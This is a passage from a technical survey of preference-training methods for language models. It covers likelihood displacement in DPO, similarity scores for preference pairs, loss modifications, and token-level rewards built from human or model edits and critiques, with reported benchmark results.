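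In this account, a preferred answer can become less likely only because the rest of the network adjusts along with the token vectors, which moves the hidden state. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state stays fixed and only the token vectors change, a preferred one-token answer cannot become less likely. This agrees with the calculation for the edited word, where raising one logit and lowering another by the same amount always favours the preferred word.

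In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one training step on a single pair. The preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. Other responses barely changed, except that one similar in meaning to the preferred response also became more likely. When they took a step on a whole dataset at once, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which let the update for one pair affect another. Razin and colleagues' experiment used only one pair but trained on it for many steps.

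The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between responses with the same label. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to favour one refusal over another.

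After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training encouraged the models to comply. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, was enough to cause the fall.

These models had two and eight billion parameters and were trained only on unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction-following, where many answers are acceptable. They expect more damage in mathematics, where few answers are correct and any probability they lose is likely to go to a wrong one.

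### Edit distance and internal similarity

These results suggest that a developer should look out for pairs that are too similar, but similarity can mean several things. Pal and colleagues pointed to small edit distances. Razin and colleagues compared that measure with one of their own, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \left\langle H_w, H_l \right\rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k} h_{x,\, y_{w,<k}}$$

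Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token *k* of the preferred response, and $H_w$ is the sum of these states over the whole response. $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A high score means that the preferred response overlaps with the rejected one more than it does with itself.

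The score comes from a formula for how fast the preferred response gains or loses probability. In the exact formula, each pair of hidden states has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients are positive in practice and set them all to one in the score.

To test the CHES score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and took five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained a separate copy of each model on each group. In every model, preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. When the researchers ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, preferred responses became more likely in almost all groups, and the few decreases were small. Edit distance therefore did not generally predict displacement, although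 Pal and colleagues had shown in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause it.

Not every measure of internal similarity works. The inner product of the two responses' last hidden states did no better than edit distance. CHES uses the hidden states across each whole response, so it is also sensitive to length. Hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a long rejected response raises the score. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, and low-scoring pairs often had a longer preferred one.

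The two sunlight answers have identical hidden states up to and including the one that predicts the edited word, and only the states for the last three words differ. $H_w$ and $H_l$ are therefore almost equal, and the score is close to zero. Two independent answers of similar length would usually score well below zero, while a pair with a much longer rejected response could score well above it. A one-word edit therefore doesn't get the highest scores, even though its two responses have similar hidden states.

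A CHES score near zero doesn't guarantee that a pair is safe from likelihood displacement. "No" and "Never" score exactly zero because the model predicts both from the same hidden state, yet training on that pair caused severe displacement. In one-word edits like this one, much may depend on how similar the two words' vectors are, which CHES doesn't measure.

Razin and colleagues filtered their refusal data using a version of the score that averages the hidden states, which removes most of the effect of length. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, because these tended to have low scores. DPO also worked without displacement on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a range of other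 models.

Razin and colleagues therefore recommend clearly distinct pairs, whereas D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend minimal revisions. Both can be right, because a pair can differ in just one very important respect, such as whether the model refuses. Pairs that differ only slightly in both wording and meaning, like two phrasings of the same refusal, would be the hardest to use.

*DCRM* (2025) proposes a score that is high when two responses differ greatly in quality but little overall. It measures overall difference by edit distance and by the gap between the probabilities that the reference model gives the two responses. The second measure is needed because two responses can have few words in common and still be about equally likely, or differ by a single word that makes one of them much less likely.

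### Remedies tested on ordinary preference pairs

Filtering discards most of the data, which a team that has paid for edits may not want to do. Most other remedies change the loss to address a gap in DPO that Kim and colleagues describe formally. If the probabilities of both responses shrink by the same factor, the loss doesn't change, and the lost probability can go to any response outside the training data. *Suan* (2026) accordingly treats displacement as a structural result of how DPO and similar methods compute their gradients. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to the same kind of gap and finds it concentrated in a few outlier tokens.

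The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

For an edited pair, adding an SFT term directly trains the model to give every shared word a higher probability, which plain DPO does not. It also trains the model to imitate any faults the editor left in, such as "Great question!". In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering raised the rates further. Contrastive preference optimization, a method from machine translation, also adds an SFT term and, as *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) explains, drops the reference model to save computation.

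Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the weight of the rejected response instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - f \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad 0 < f < 1$$

The tokens before the edit would then keep a fraction 1 − *f* of their upward push. If *f* were 0.95, a hundred of these tokens would together get as much push as five tokens that appeared only in the preferred response.

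Yang and colleagues show that a smaller *f* makes preferred responses more likely but usually reduces the margin over rejected ones. With Llama 3 8B, an *f* of 0.9 scored 6.74 out of 10 on MT-Bench, DPO scored 6.51, and an *f* of 0.5 scored 6.12. The scores don't follow a smooth pattern, since 0.95 did slightly worse than DPO. The effect on probabilities is much clearer. Perplexity on held-out preferred responses, a measure of how badly the model predicts them, was 4.5 with *f* at 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO. Setting *f* to 1.05, which gives the rejected response extra weight, soon led to unreadable output.

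DPO's loss derives from an objective that keeps the trained model close to the reference model across all possible responses. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, which constrains the model only on responses in the training data. Under mild assumptions, any optimum of the weaker objective leaves those responses, including the preferred ones, with at most 37 per cent of their original probability.

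The figure of 37 per cent comes from *t* log *t*, the function DPO uses to measure distance from the reference model, where *t* is a response's probability relative to its probability under that model. This function has its minimum at *t* = 1/*e*, or about 0.37. A function whose minimum is at 1 or above removes this particular cause of displacement, and Pipano and colleagues chose ½(log *t*)². Their method, SquaredPO, is DPO with a separate β for each response, equal to the original β divided by *t*. When a preferred response becomes half as likely, its β doubles, and so does the restraint on further change.

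Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. After one pass through the data, DPO's summaries beat those of the original model 51.8 per cent of the time and SquaredPO's 50.8 per cent. After four passes, DPO had fallen to 34.7 per cent, while SquaredPO was at 51.0 per cent. SquaredPO prevented the decline from long training but barely improved on the original model. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. With DPO, 99.6 per cent of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. They prove that their condition is necessary to prevent displacement but not that it is sufficient.

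Two other papers keep the difficult pairs but use them differently. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) builds on curriculum learning, which orders training examples by difficulty. On UltraFeedback, its method outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes treating pairs of very similar responses as comparisons that carry some local information, without applying a margin loss to them directly.

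UltraFeedback's responses come from different models answering the same prompt, so results on it don't show how these methods handle pairs that share most of their text. The dataset does contain some identical or nearly identical pairs. Yang and colleagues quote one in which the preferred and rejected answers are both "Female."

### Remedies tested on edited pairs

Besides DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues designed with small edit distances in mind, two methods have had tests on edited pairs. The first is anchored preference optimization (APO), from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. Write *r*(*y*) for β log π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*), the scaled change in a response's log-probability. APO has two main versions:

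$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r(y_w)) + \sigma(r(y_l))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r(y_w)) - \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both, the rejected one further. The choice depends on how the preferred responses compare with what the model usually writes. If they are better, the model should learn to produce them, so APO-zero is the better fit. If they are worse, making them more likely would do harm, even though they are better than the rejected responses, so APO-down is the better fit. Corrections by a stronger editor are normally better than what the model usually writes, and APO-zero was the best objective for D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' revisions.

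At the start of training, APO-zero updates each pair in the same direction as DPO, so the updates to the words before an edit still cancel. The two methods differ once the responses' probabilities change, because σ flattens away from zero, which weakens the push on whichever response has changed more. If *r* has fallen to −3 for the rejected response and to −0.5 for the preferred one, the upward push on the preferred response is about five times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one, so the shared words become more likely too.

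D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked these quantities on 100 held-out pairs from each of their datasets. APO-zero kept both responses' probabilities the highest and APO-down pushed them the lowest. DPO resembled APO-zero at first and APO-down later. On the revised pairs, the model still gave its original responses a higher probability than the revisions at the end of training, because the originals had started far ahead. Probabilities alone are also a weak guide to the quality of the resulting model. The curves for revisions looked much like those for answers GPT-4-turbo had written from scratch, although the two datasets led to very different benchmark results. Because the revisions were often large, the experiment doesn't test APO on edits of a word or two.

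In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) study pairs with much smaller differences. Their models extract information from text and write it as structured records, so two outputs can share all their field names and punctuation and differ in one label. They find two faults in DPO on such pairs: part of its update goes to formatting tokens that don't affect correctness, and it can increase the margin between the two outputs while making a rare but correct label less likely. Shared tokens before the first difference cancel, so the first fault must come from later tokens, which follow different text in each output. For example, if one output is missing a record near the beginning, everything after that point has a different context.

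Fodeh and colleagues made the rejected outputs by damaging correct ones. They swapped a label for one that the model often confused with it, deleted a record, added a false one or changed a link between records. About 60 per cent of the pairs came from the model's own mistakes on held-out data, and the rest from ambiguities that experts had identified. Their loss adds an SFT-style term that applies only to low-confidence tokens in the preferred output. Compared with SFT alone, it raised label and link scores by a relative 11.6 per cent on SciERC, a benchmark of scientific text, and it beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison.

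This is the best evidence that preference training can work on pairs that differ by a few tokens, but it comes from tasks with a fixed format and a single correct output. The researchers also made the pairs by adding an error to a correct answer, whereas most corrective feedback starts with an error and fixes it. Pal and colleagues' assumption is most likely to hold for pairs like these, so a protective term may matter more for them than for an edited chatbot response.

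Another option is to apply DPO to the edit alone. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* gives a loss that compares the editor's replacement with the words it replaced, given the same preceding text, and ignores everything afterwards. This removes the opposing pushes on later shared words, but the replacement could still lose probability, as "No" did. The paper proposes this version only as an alternative to its SFT-style loss and leaves comparing the two to future work.

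## Turning edits into rewards for words and spans

An edit shows where a response went wrong, but plain DPO adds up the terms for every token and doesn't use that information. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that do. A program aligns the draft with its correction and labels the words that changed. Training can then give those words more weight in the loss, or reward and penalise them individually. Researchers can also use the labels to train a second model to mark faults in uncorrected responses.

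### Finding the changed words

The usual way to align two texts is the calculation behind edit distance. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* words of the draft *y* and the first *j* words of the correction *y′*. Then

$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{delete } y_i \\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{insert } y'_j \\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + [\,y_i \neq y'_j\,] & \text{keep or substitute} \end{cases}$$

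where the square bracket is 1 if the two words differ and 0 if they match. A program fills in a table of these values, then traces back through the choices that led to the final one. For the last sentence of the sunlight answer, the trace keeps eight words and replaces "seconds" with "minutes". "Seconds" gets a bad label, "minutes" gets a good one, and the other words are neutral.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses the same recurrence but keeps only the total distance, which becomes one reward for the whole response. A local reward needs the trace as well, and the trace isn't always unique. Suppose an editor changes "After dinner we walked" to "We walked after dinner". Three alignments tie at four edits each:

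| Words kept | Labelled bad in the draft | Labelled good in the correction |
|---|---|---|
| after dinner | we walked | we walked |
| we walked | after dinner | after dinner |
| none | all four words | all four words |

Suppose an editor changes "After dinner we walked" to "We walked after dinner". None of the words was wrong, but the word-level edit distance is four, and the labels depend on how the program breaks ties. If the editor also replaces "walked" with "ran", the distance is still four. The program will then label either two or four words of the draft as bad, although only one needed replacing.

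Labels for words also have to become labels for tokens. When another model quotes the faulty text, a program must find that quotation in the response. *BALTO* (2026), a method for reducing false statements, looks first for an exact match, then for a match that ignores differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation. If it can't isolate the wrong part of a claim, it labels the whole claim.

Two models may also split the same word differently. In an example from *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), the model being trained splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the scoring model splits it into "unhappy" and "ness". The method divides the score for "unhappy" by letter count, so "un" gets two-sevenths of it, and "happiness" gets the other five-sevenths plus the whole score for "ness".

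### Giving changed words more weight

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used corrections to reduce hallucinations in a model that answers questions about images. A hallucination here is a claim the image doesn't support, such as a mention of an object that isn't there. Annotators corrected the false segments in about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Of these corrections, 41 per cent were to objects and 20 per cent to positions.

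The training method is DPO with a different score for each response. In place of log π(*y* | *x*), it uses

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{kept}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{changed}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where *N* is the number of kept tokens plus γ times the number of changed ones. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5. In the targeted edit of the sunlight answer, counting words as tokens, "minutes" would make up 5/31 of the total weight, or 16 per cent, instead of 1/27, or 4 per cent.

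In plain DPO, the words before an edit cancel because they count equally in both responses. Dividing by *N* stops long responses from getting larger scores, but it also prevents this cancellation when the two responses differ in length. If an editor replaced "seconds" with two words, *N* would be 36 for the correction and 31 for the draft. The shared opening would then count for slightly more in the draft, which is the rejected response, and training would push the opening's probability down.

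The method reduced hallucinations, but the extra weight explains little of the improvement. On a test with 146 prompts, human annotators found hallucinations in 74.7 per cent of the original model's responses. Fine-tuning on human-written answers to questions about images lowered this to 65.1 per cent. Adding plain DPO on the corrections lowered it to 57.5 per cent, and using the weighted version instead lowered it to 55.5 per cent, a difference of three responses. The weighted version led to fewer errors about positions than plain DPO but more about numbers.

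The corrections themselves seem to have been efficient training data. After training on 200 of them, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from another project. The two datasets may differ in more than format, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

A later version of the idea, in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), also uses edit distance to find the changed tokens and gives them more weight in DPO. Its weights adapt to what the model has already learned.

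### Training on the changed words alone

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, went further and gave the kept words no weight at all. Their method, FIGA, raises the probability of words that the editor added and lowers that of words the editor removed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FIGA}} = -a \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{added}} \log \pi(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t}) \;-\; c \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{kept}} \log \pi(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t}) \;+\; b \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{removed}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

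A substitution counts as one removal and one addition. The main experiments set *a* to 1, *b* to 0.5 and *c* to 0. On the sunlight answer, FIGA would train the model to write "minutes" and avoid "seconds", but wouldn't train it to imitate "Great question!".

The researchers started with prompts that already had a good reference answer and kept those where a reward model gave a low score to the answer from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and a high score to the reference. GPT-3.5 then revised Alpaca's answer as little as possible, using the reference as a guide. The 17,333 revisions averaged 39 edits from Alpaca's answers, compared with 76 for the references. The revisions' average reward was 1.78, about midway between Alpaca's −1.07 and the references' 3.94.

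| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 31.7 |
| DPO | 32.7 |
| FIGA | 34.9 |
| FIGA without a penalty on removed words | 34.2 |
| FIGA with a weight of 0.3 on kept words | 33.0 |
| FIGA with references in place of revisions | 31.1 |
| FIGA with a penalty on every removed word | 28.1 |

The average combines six benchmarks with the score from the reward model that selected the training data, so it favours FIGA somewhat. Nearly all the benefit of the penalty came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where it raised the score from 37.0 to 42.0. In a later comparison by another team, FIGA lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average on question answering from 58.9 to 54.9.

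The last row of the table shows how much damage a penalty can do. The standard version of FIGA avoids this damage by penalising a removed word only if the model gives it a probability above about 55 per cent. The threshold is necessary because, when training lowers log *p* for a word with probability *p*, the downward push on the word's logit is 1 − *p*. The push therefore keeps growing as the word becomes less likely, even when the model has almost stopped using it.

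### Penalising a span without knowing the right answer

Machine translation has a large supply of marked errors. For an annual competition, professional translators mark each faulty span in the competing systems' output and label the error's type and severity, using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The annotations do not include corrections.

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained translation models directly on about 59,000 of these marked translations. For each faulty span, the loss is

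$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}} = -|w| \log\left(1 - \prod_{t \,\in\, \text{span}} p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token *t* and *w* depends on severity, with 5 for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. The loss approaches zero as the span becomes unlikely, so the push fades. When the researchers tried lowering the log-probability of the span instead, as FIGA does, the results were clearly worse in both of the language pairs they tested.

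Treating the span as a unit also handles text that is wrong only because of what comes before it. In the paper's example, a system writes "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "a blessing in adversity", and the model splits the wrong word into "dis" and "guise". The mistake is "dis", because "guise" is the right continuation after it.

Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.3 and "guise" 0.98. If the loss penalised each token separately, with −log(1 − *p*), the push on each token's logit would equal *p*, so "guise" would get more than three times the push that "dis" gets. With the span-level loss, the push is proportional to 1 − *p*, so "dis" gets 35 times as much as "guise".

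The full method trains normally on correct text before the first error and ignores correct text after it, because that text follows words the model should no longer produce. The table shows each step's contribution, measured by MetricX, an automatic error score where lower is better.

| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| SFT on all tokens | 3.57 | 4.25 |
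| SFT on error-free tokens | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| With the span penalty added | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| With text after the first error ignored | 2.94 | 4.09 |

MetricX was trained on some of the same annotations. COMET, another automatic metric, was not, but it ranked the steps in the same order for German. DPO on pairs made from the same translations had a MetricX score of 3.79 for German, worse than SFT. For Chinese, its MetricX score was slightly better than the full method's, but its COMET score was much worse.

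### Reward models for different kinds of error

The methods described so far learn from a fixed set of marked or corrected responses. Reinforcement learning needs a model that can mark new responses automatically.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained three reward models for long answers to factual questions. Annotators marked errors in the answers and also wrote corrected versions, but the reward models were trained only on the marks. One model checks each clause for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, another checks each sentence for factual errors, and the third scores the whole answer for missing information. The first two score clauses and sentences rather than words because annotators seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error.

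The reward for the token at position *t* is

$$r_t = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k(x, y, j)$ is the score that reward model *k* gives to segment *j*, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. The final term discourages the model being trained from moving far from its starting point. The researchers optimised this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

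Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing several answers to the same question. Writing an answer took about fifteen. As scored by the factual reward model, 81.6 per cent of sentences were free of factual errors after training with the three rewards, compared with 78.1 per cent after training with a single preference-based reward and 75.6 per cent after training on human-written answers to every question. In a human comparison of overall quality on 200 questions, the three-reward model won 30.5 per cent of the time and the single-reward model 24.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

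That comparison changes both the type of feedback and its location. A separate experiment on toxic language changes only the location. Both versions used the same toxicity detector, but one scored the finished text and the other scored the change in toxicity after each sentence. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores, which also left the text more fluent.

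Separate rewards can conflict. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences without factual errors fell from 86 to 76 per cent. When they removed the relevance reward, the model copied long passages from its sources.

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* that the size of a local reward matters as well as its location. They used xCOMET, a model that predicts error spans and their severity, to assign a reward to every word of a translation. With the standard MQM values of 0 for correct words and −1, −5 and −25 for increasingly serious errors, the results were no better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With values of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the same categories, the translation model improved on every metric except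 one based on matching characters. The researchers attribute the improvement to the smoother steps between values.

Their human evaluations suggest that local rewards help most with long texts. On 200 mostly short passages, two professional translators rated the versions trained with word-level and sentence-level rewards about equally. On a second set, with sources of up to about 1,000 characters, the word-level version scored 82.6 out of 100, 2.3 points more than the sentence-level version, and its lead was larger for longer sources.

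### Using an editor's probabilities as rewards

An editing model can supply the rewards itself. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for mathematics and question answering. Its method, RLMEC, first samples solutions from the model being trained and collects the wrong ones. Claude 2, a leading model in 2023, receives each wrong solution with the question and a correct reference. It identifies the first wrong step and rewrites the solution with as few changes as possible.

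These examples train a smaller model to do the same two tasks. Because the rewriter learns to copy whatever is correct, it should give a high probability to correct tokens and a low one to tokens it would replace. RLMEC therefore runs the rewriter over the original attempt and converts its probabilities into rewards:

$$R_t = \text{clip}\left(\pi_{\text{RM}}(y_t \mid x, s, y, y_{<t}) - 0.5,\;\; \text{low},\;\; \text{high}\right)$$

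Here *s* is the reference solution, and the clip function keeps the result between low and high. For a wrong solution, the range is −0.1 to 0. A token with a probability of 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and one with a probability of 0.02 gets −0.1. The sunlight answer would receive a small penalty only on "seconds". For a correct solution, the range is 0 to 0.5, so training reinforces the tokens to which the rewriter assigns high probability and doesn't penalise the others.

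PPO then adjusts the model using the gradient

$$\sum_t \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\, R_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy that generated the attempt. A limit on the ratio keeps any single update small.

These rewards discourage a wrong token without showing the model what to write instead. RLMEC therefore adds an SFT term on the rewritten solution, with more weight on the tokens that alignment identifies as changed. Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on a 13-billion-parameter model. ECQA and ARC are question-answering benchmarks, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

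| Version | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1 | 62.5 | 56.6 | 41.3 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.5 | 65.2 | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| Without token-level supervision | 78.8 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 44.5 |
| SFT term only | 77.9 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| Without the SFT term | 74.3 | 61.3 | 7.4 | 20.1 |

Token-level supervision added less than a point on three benchmarks and slightly lowered the fourth. Without the SFT term, the model almost lost the ability to solve GSM8K problems. In mathematics, the minimally edited solutions therefore helped mainly as examples to imitate. For a 7-billion-parameter model, simple SFT that included the rewriter's corrections averaged 38.1 on mathematics, close to RLMEC's 38.2. RLMEC had a clearer lead on question answering, with 62.1 against 60.9.

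The 7-billion-parameter model learned more from a rewriter of its own size than from a larger one with 13 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a rewriter built from the same starting model makes predictions closer to those of the model it evaluates. *Edit, Don't Imitate* later used an editor's probabilities in a similar way.

### From critiques to token rewards

Many people who criticise a response never write a corrected version. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts written criticism into rewards directly. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and then quotes the spans it praised or faulted. Each token in a praised span gets +1, each token in a faulted span gets −1, and all others get 0. An 8-billion-parameter model learns to produce the critique and the quotations, and PPO trains the policy on the resulting rewards.

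One test of Text2Grad used Scheurer and colleagues' collection of Reddit summaries with written feedback, which allows a comparison with their method of fine-tuning on refinements. Text2Grad scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human summary, compared with 0.259 for fine-tuning on refinements and 0.262 for PPO with one reward per summary. Across four programming benchmarks, Text2Grad averaged 66.1 per cent, compared with 62.3 for refinements and 62.5 for PPO. When GPT-4o marked spans without reasoning first, Text2Grad's programming average fell to 59.2, below the 61.1 of the model before training.

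The model that marks the spans is inaccurate. On general questions, GPT-4o had also marked only 46 per cent of the tokens the model marked as bad, and the model found only 22 per cent of the tokens GPT-4o marked. Text2Grad still beat PPO on those questions. Wang and colleagues argue that a missed token only weakens the signal, whereas a reward with the wrong sign pushes training in the wrong direction. When they labelled about 70 per cent of tokens instead of 30, many of the extra labels fell on words like "the" and "of", and ROUGE-L dropped to 0.196.

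More recent methods find the relevant tokens by re-scoring a response, much as Hübotter and colleagues do with feedback in the prompt. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) does this for training with several rewards, each with its own automatic checker. For each reward, the model re-scores its own response twice, once with every checker's findings in the prompt and once with that checker's findings removed. The tokens whose predictions change most are the most relevant to that reward. In one example, a database query selects the wrong column, but ordinary training credits the whole query because it passes the other checks. Re-scoring concentrates the penalty on a few words that include the selected column.

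If the model can retry a task from the point of failure, the two attempts don't need to be aligned. *R³L* (2026) has a model reflect on a failed attempt and start again from a chosen turn. The two attempts are identical up to that turn, so training updates only on what follows.

Some methods use a reward model instead of a correction or critique. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes one that estimates each token's contribution from a reward model's hidden states. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) combines the reward model's gradients with the direction in which training would move the model at each token. These methods can use existing reward models, but they can only locate faults that the reward model has learned to detect.

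### Faults that have no location

Local rewards work best when a fault occupies a definite stretch of text, which an omission does not. Suppose the sunlight answer should have mentioned that the travel time varies slightly over the year. If an editor adds a sentence saying so, FIGA or RLHF-V can train on it because it appears in the correction. A method that only marks the draft can't register the omission, because the missing sentence isn't there to mark.

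In Text2Grad's own example, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the spans marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", neither of which is the missing information. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by judging completeness only for the whole answer.

A fault can also have several equally good repairs, and its location then depends on which one the editor chooses. An editor can correct "eight seconds" by changing "seconds" to "minutes" or "eight" to "500", and alignment marks a different word as wrong in each case. RLMEC could penalize both words. If its rewriter gave "eight" a probability of 0.4 because it would often write "500" there, "eight" would get the full penalty of −0.1. "Seconds" would then get the same penalty, even though changing either word is enough.

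Structural faults span the whole response. The cumulative rewrite of the sunlight answer moves the conclusion to the front, so aligning the two versions would label that entire sentence as bad at the end and good at the beginning. Raising its probability at the beginning is useful, but lowering it at the end of a draft that hasn't yet answered the question could teach the model to omit the conclusion.

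A reward for the whole response can cover order, tone and completeness, while local rewards address specific errors. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) combines them by giving each token the reward for its sentence plus two rewards for the whole response. The developer then has to choose a weight for each reward, and Wu and colleagues' experiments show that such weights can change a model's behaviour considerably.

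Alignment also doesn't show when one error follows from another. If the sunlight answer went on to say that the light arrives before you could tie your shoes, that would be a sensible conclusion from "eight seconds", but a full correction would change it too, so alignment would label it as a separate fault. Zhang and colleagues' span loss protects "guise" after "dis", but it can't connect spans in different sentences.

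Ignoring correct text after the first error avoids some of this confusion, but it discards text that may still be useful. It helped for German but made no difference on MetricX for Chinese. RLMEC's rewriter has to find the first wrong step, but the rewards still cover every token. The rewriter's probabilities may be less reliable for tokens after an error, because it learned to write corrected solutions in which the error is gone.

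## Direct comparisons of edited and independently written responses in preference training

An edited response and its original can also serve as an ordinary preference pair, with no word-level rewards. Few experiments have tested whether a model learns more from such pairs than from pairs with an independently written response. In the most direct test, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had one model revise another model's answers and also write its own. A later study, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), compares single edits with cumulative rewrites.

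### Revised answers and new answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their method CLAIR, for "contrastive learning from AI revisions". They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they planned to train, answer each one. GPT-4-turbo then revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, with instructions to copy everything it didn't correct. The revision became the preferred response and Llama's answer the rejected one.

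In a second dataset, "Stronger Preferred", GPT-4-turbo wrote its own answers to the same prompts. These were the preferred responses, and Llama's answers were again the rejected ones. In two other datasets, a judge chose the preferred response from each pair. One had GPT-4-turbo choose the better of two Llama answers. The other used UltraFeedback's existing judged pairs, which came from other models, most of them weaker than Llama. After filtering, each dataset had 29,000 to 32,000 pairs.

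The researchers trained Llama on each dataset with five objectives. SFT uses only the preferred responses. DPO, the two versions of APO, and KTO-pair are contrastive, meaning they use both responses in a pair. KTO-pair resembles APO-zero but measures each response's change relative to how far the model has drifted overall. They trained for 18 passes through the data in each run and tested the model after every pass.

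The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers from 16 existing benchmarks. Llama scored 41.45 per cent on the June 2024 version, about 17 points behind GPT-4-turbo, and 40.5 per cent on the August version, which has different questions. The table shows how many points each kind of training added for the best of the 18 checkpoints, with the average for all checkpoints in brackets.

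| Objective | Revisions, June | Independent answers, June | Revisions, August | Independent answers, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
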